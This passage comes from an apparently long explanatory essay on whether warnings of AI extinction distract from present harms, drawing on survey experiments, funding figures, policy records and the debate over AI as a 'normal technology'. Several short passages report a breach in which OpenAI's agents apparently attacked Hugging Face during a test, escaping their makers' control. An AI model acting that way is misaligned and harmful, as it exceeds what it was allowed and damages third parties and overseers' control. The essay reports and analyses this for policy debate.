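| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
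| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven estimates for immediate risks are increases, including the only one that is statistically significant at the 5% level. In the first study, reading about extinction made people slightly more inclined to think that AI could also cause ordinary harms. All these effects are small. A rise of 0.28 on a five-point scale is 7% of the distance from the lowest rating to the highest.

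The exception is in the second study, where people's ratings of how serious immediate harms would be fell by 0.42 points. In a single test, chance would rarely produce a change that large. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and even if the headlines had no effect, three or four of 69 tests would probably pass the 5% threshold by luck. After an adjustment for this, the result just misses the threshold. The third study found no such fall, and its figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which makes a fall as large as the one in the second study unlikely. The article's title is still a little stronger than its evidence, because the two studies that asked about seriousness had different results.

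In the third study, participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. But they rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd because an existential harm could end humanity. People may use a ten-point scale to express how much something bothers them rather than to compare the number of victims.

The experiments are good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines doesn't make people dismiss present harms, but they can't measure the effect of years of coverage. By February 2024, extinction warnings had been prominent for a year. If those warnings had already changed participants' priorities, an experiment that showed them five more headlines would not detect the change.

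Critics also worry that attention to extinction displaces attention to immediate harms, as when a newspaper with limited space runs stories about extinction instead of bias. The comparison with the control group doesn't test this. Hoes and Gilardi also had a group that read only about immediate harms, and they have published their data, so anyone could compare that group with the one that read about extinction. Ratings still don't capture the choices a legislature has to make when its time is limited, because participants can raise their scores for extinction without lowering their scores for bias.

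*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, takes the Zurich result as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more cautious in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, concludes that the experiments count against a simple distraction effect on individuals but do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

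### Money and lawmakers' time

Suppose a legislature held 20 hearings on AI last year, all about present harms, and holds 40 this year, 15 of them about catastrophe. The share of hearings on present harms has fallen from 100% to about 63%, but their number has risen from 20 to 25. A critic could cite the falling share and a defender the rising number, but neither would know how many hearings on present harms there would have been if nobody had warned of catastrophe.

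Critics often say that talk of existential risk creates hype, which attracts investment and distracts from present problems. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the investment and rapid development then made people worry about existential risk. It also doubts that more hype would necessarily distract from present harms, since AI companies' recent statements show strong concern about immediate harms that could hurt their brands.

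The evidence about funding is thin. The Ford Foundation is a main backer of groups that study AI's present harms. Its 2021 grant to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, was worth about $114,000 a year. It made a new grant of about $443,000 a year in August 2023, three months after hundreds of AI scientists and executives had signed a statement on extinction. Over the same period, its support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, without setting a timetable.

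These sums are small compared with the roughly $570 million that AI safety funders gave in 2025, but the difference doesn't show that one cause took money from the other. The biggest safety donors had been funding work on catastrophic risks for years, and might otherwise have spent the money on pandemics or global health. If AI safety has taken their money from anything, it may be from work on other catastrophic risks, which gets far less funding.

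The most useful evidence on media coverage would be a count of stories about each kind of harm over several years, but there doesn't seem to be one. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sorts the harms described in news stories into categories, including existential risk. A breakdown like this can show what journalists write about, but not what they would have written about without the talk of catastrophe.

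Google searches give a rough idea of what the public noticed. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) examined searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low, peaking when the extinction statement came out. Searches for "AI suicide" rose far higher in August 2025, after news reports about a 16-year-old who had killed himself following conversations with a chatbot. Searches for "AI regulation", previously close to zero, also jumped. Trippenbach and colleagues warn that search data are volatile, but in this case a present harm got more attention than extinction did.

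The policy record is mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI came out five months after the extinction statement and dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as catastrophic risks. But at the Bletchley summit that week, three of the four round tables on risks were about dangers related to catastrophe. The British organisers said that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle issues such as bias. In 2024 American state legislators introduced about 700 bills on AI and passed dozens, according to *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. California's SB 1047 was only one of those bills. Nobody seems to have measured how much time lawmakers spend on each subject, or whether the time they spend on catastrophe reduces the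 time they spend on present harms.

### The case for political influence

Bareis and colleagues argue that talk of existential risk has political power whether or not it is true. A story about the end of humanity is dramatic, so journalists and politicians respond to it. If the story includes a sudden loss of control, they also feel they have little time to act. Precise-looking probabilities make a speculative claim sound objective and give its author the status of an expert. When the companies building AI tell the story, they can be sure of an audience. Bareis and colleagues conclude that because attention is limited, giving it to one possible future takes it away from another future or a present problem.

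Critics give examples of this influence. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about a "risk of extinction" in a speech to the European Parliament. A year later Yoshua Bengio, a leading computer scientist who has warned of catastrophe, became chair of a working group on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. These examples show that people who worry about catastrophe have access to power, but they don't show what von der Leyen or the working group neglected as a result.

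Another example from Bareis and colleagues works against their argument. They say that Vice President JD Vance's ties to the technology investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen moved existential risk to the centre of American policy, but they also describe Andreessen as an accelerationist, someone who wants AI to advance faster. President Trump also dismissed the warnings in September 2026, which hardly suggests that his government is preoccupied with existential risk.

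Their point about limited attention holds when the time available for AI is fixed, as it is for a committee that deals only with AI. It holds less well for politics as a whole. Politicians spent far more time on AI in 2026 than before ChatGPT, and they probably took much of that time from subjects unrelated to AI.

Sinha worries more specifically that expressions such as "rogue agency" suggest that software has a mind of its own, which could lead lawmakers to regulate an imaginary creature and overlook the company that failed to contain its product. That could happen, but after the Hugging Face breach, many people called OpenAI's agents rogue and the company still faced a Senate investigation and a lawsuit from California's attorney general.

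### Policies that could backfire

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades as people found uses for them. They argue that governments may make the dangers of ordinary AI worse by preparing for superintelligence.

The conflict is mainly over who should have powerful AI. Someone who fears superintelligence may want only a few organisations to have it, because a government can keep watch over a few. Narayanan and Kapoor call this approach nonproliferation, after the policy for nuclear weapons. It includes licences to build AI models, export controls and bans on open models. They think it would do damage in several ways:

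- Many services would depend on the same few models, so one flaw could affect them all, much as computer worms exploited the dominance of Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.
- Only a few companies' employees would have the access that serious safety research requires.
- Defenders could lose useful tools, while determined attackers trained their own.
- A leaked model or a cheaper training method could undo the policy overnight, and a country that had relied on it would have few other defences.
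- Enforcement would have to become harsher as powerful models became cheaper to build.

They would rather build resilience, which means preparing society to withstand harm wherever it comes from. Their main example is phishing, emails that trick people into revealing passwords. An AI model can't distinguish a marketer from a fraudster when either asks for a persuasive email. Making the model refuse such requests would inconvenience marketers, and fraudsters could use another model. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training help against phishing whether a person or an AI wrote the email. For biological weapons, the equivalent is to control dangerous materials and screen orders for synthetic DNA.

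Narayanan and Kapoor also object to restricting people's freedom because of a danger that may not exist. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts against its makers' intentions and causes a disaster, a speculative risk. They mean that the true risk might be zero and that researchers could find out whether it is. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid called YR4 a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should pay for research on misalignment before restricting people's freedom because of it.

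The choice between the two approaches still depends on probabilities. Suppose, with invented figures, that restricting powerful models does 10 units of harm if AI is a normal technology and prevents 1,000 units if superintelligence would otherwise escape control. If p is the chance of such an escape, restriction is worthwhile when

1,000 × p > 10 × (1 − p)

which means when p is above about 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that restriction would work for long. If it had only a 10% chance of working, it would prevent 100 units on average, and p would have to be above about 9%.

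Narayanan and Kapoor reject calculations like this because nobody has a sound basis for estimating p. That is true, and insurers have the same problem. But a government that rejects restriction is also betting that p is low or that restriction would fail. Narayanan and Kapoor have good arguments that it would fail. The knowledge needed to build powerful models is widespread, and AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, the scarce material that made nuclear weapons easier to control.

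Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the harm nonproliferation would do, that harm is mostly a forecast, because governments have adopted few such policies. SB 53, the best example of a law inspired by fear of catastrophe, has rules on transparency, incident reports and whistleblowers. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend similar measures, which they think are useful whatever AI turns out to be. According to a review on the legal site Jotwell, their argument doesn't extend to laws about present harms such as deepfakes, so it isn't a general case against regulating AI.

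### The argument in 2026

The journalist Derek Thompson agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor about jobs but not about danger. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he argued that AI's risks were abnormal enough to justify stopping companies from selling some products. Kapoor and Narayanan answered that month in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call an intervention extraordinary if it acts on harms that have not happened yet, restricts people who did not cause them or bypasses the normal process of government. The more of these features it has, the stronger the justification it needs.

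Their main precedent is encryption. In the 1990s the American government restricted exports of encryption software, saying it would help criminals, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. The government later lifted most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

They also concede that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, so the slow spread that protects jobs doesn't protect against cyberattacks. They accept that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk, and that restricting access to the most capable models might help for a short time. But they expect open models to catch up within months, so they want governments to use that time to strengthen defences. Anthropic did something similar in April with its limited release of Mythos Preview.

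The breach in July tested two claims that Narayanan and Kapoor made in 2025. They had written that AI would have to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones, and that a machine that broke rules to reach its goal would be shut down at once. OpenAI's agents did the damage during a test, before anyone had trusted them with anything, and OpenAI took days to trace the attack to them. But Narayanan and Kapoor had also written that the best protection would come from potential victims' defences, and Hugging Face did contain the attack.

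Narayanan (2026), in a July lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, made the normal-technology view explicitly conditional: it holds unless there is a sudden break with the past, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI. On 10 November, the day *AI 2027* moved its forecast for automated research to 2027, Kapoor and Narayanan launched a research organisation that will study whether this is happening.

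Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they see a growing gap between open-ended work and tasks whose answers are easy to check, where AI has advanced rapidly. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers AI agents had produced. METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic concerned well-specified tasks, so both results can be right. The two groups disagree about how soon AI will become good at the open-ended part of research, and this should get easier to settle as both repeat their measurements.

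Some critics reject Narayanan and Kapoor's premise that AI is a normal technology but accept parts of their policy. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, says that a technology isn't normal just because its effects are slow at first. But it says the two may be right about policy, because slowing down defenders is even more dangerous if AI is exceptional. The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026), replying in *AI is not a normal technology*, reduces the dispute to whether AI will eventually do everything people can do, and sees no reason why it won't. The answer matters a great deal for jobs, but less for deciding whether to ban open models, because a very capable AI could help both attackers and defenders.

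The two camps also agree on a good deal of policy. Kapoor (2025), in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, lists measures including independent audits, keeping AI from controlling critical systems on its own, and preventing unmonitored recursive self-improvement. The last measure addresses the catastrophe that Narayanan and Kapoor consider most speculative.

### Which warnings move people to act

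Narayanan and Kapoor admit that governments have neglected resilience, because it requires many agencies to cooperate and spend money. Public pressure might change that, but warnings of extinction may be a poor way to create it. On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

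Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a politician. Respondents saw each message three or four times on average, alongside different messages each time. A message scores well if people often pick it as most likely to make them act and seldom as least likely. Because they had to choose, respondents couldn't call everything important, as people could in the Zurich experiments.

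Jobs ranked first and children second. Existential risk ranked last of six overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that it ranked low because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to a danger outside their experience. They acknowledge that they have not tested these explanations for AI.

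The scores only rank the messages against each other. If messages about jobs would persuade 30% of people to sign a petition, messages about extinction could rank last whether they would persuade 25% or 2%. The test also measured what people said would move them, not what they did, and three messages are a small sample of the ways to describe an existential risk.

The research has a campaigning purpose. Two of its four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, one works for the communications agency Blue State, and one for the Centre for Future Generations, the think tank that published five AI scenarios. They take the danger of extinction seriously, so their result goes against what they might have hoped to find. But they also use it to recommend that campaigners talk about jobs and children, and then steer public anger towards audits, safety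 tests and liability rules that would also reduce catastrophic risks. People worried about catastrophe would then be drawing attention to present harms, the reverse of the usual complaint. Parents who joined a campaign about chatbots might still object if they learned that its organisers were mainly interested in catastrophic risks.

Ordinary voters who acted mostly opposed data centres, over electricity bills, water and pollution. That fits the finding that people respond to what affects them directly. The response to Jacob Coxon's warning in autumn 2026 is weaker evidence against this finding than it first appears. The warning reached a huge audience and senators acted within days, which no campaign about jobs had come close to achieving. But viewing a post takes much less effort than contacting a politician, and the senators who acted also cited the Hugging Face breach.

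The breach may also have changed how people hear such warnings. In October 2025, an AI escaping its makers' control was an abstract idea to most people, but a year later it was a news story with a named victim. According to Trippenbach and colleagues' theory, a concrete event should move people more than an abstract one. If the test were run again, which would take two days, the same 18 messages might rank differently.
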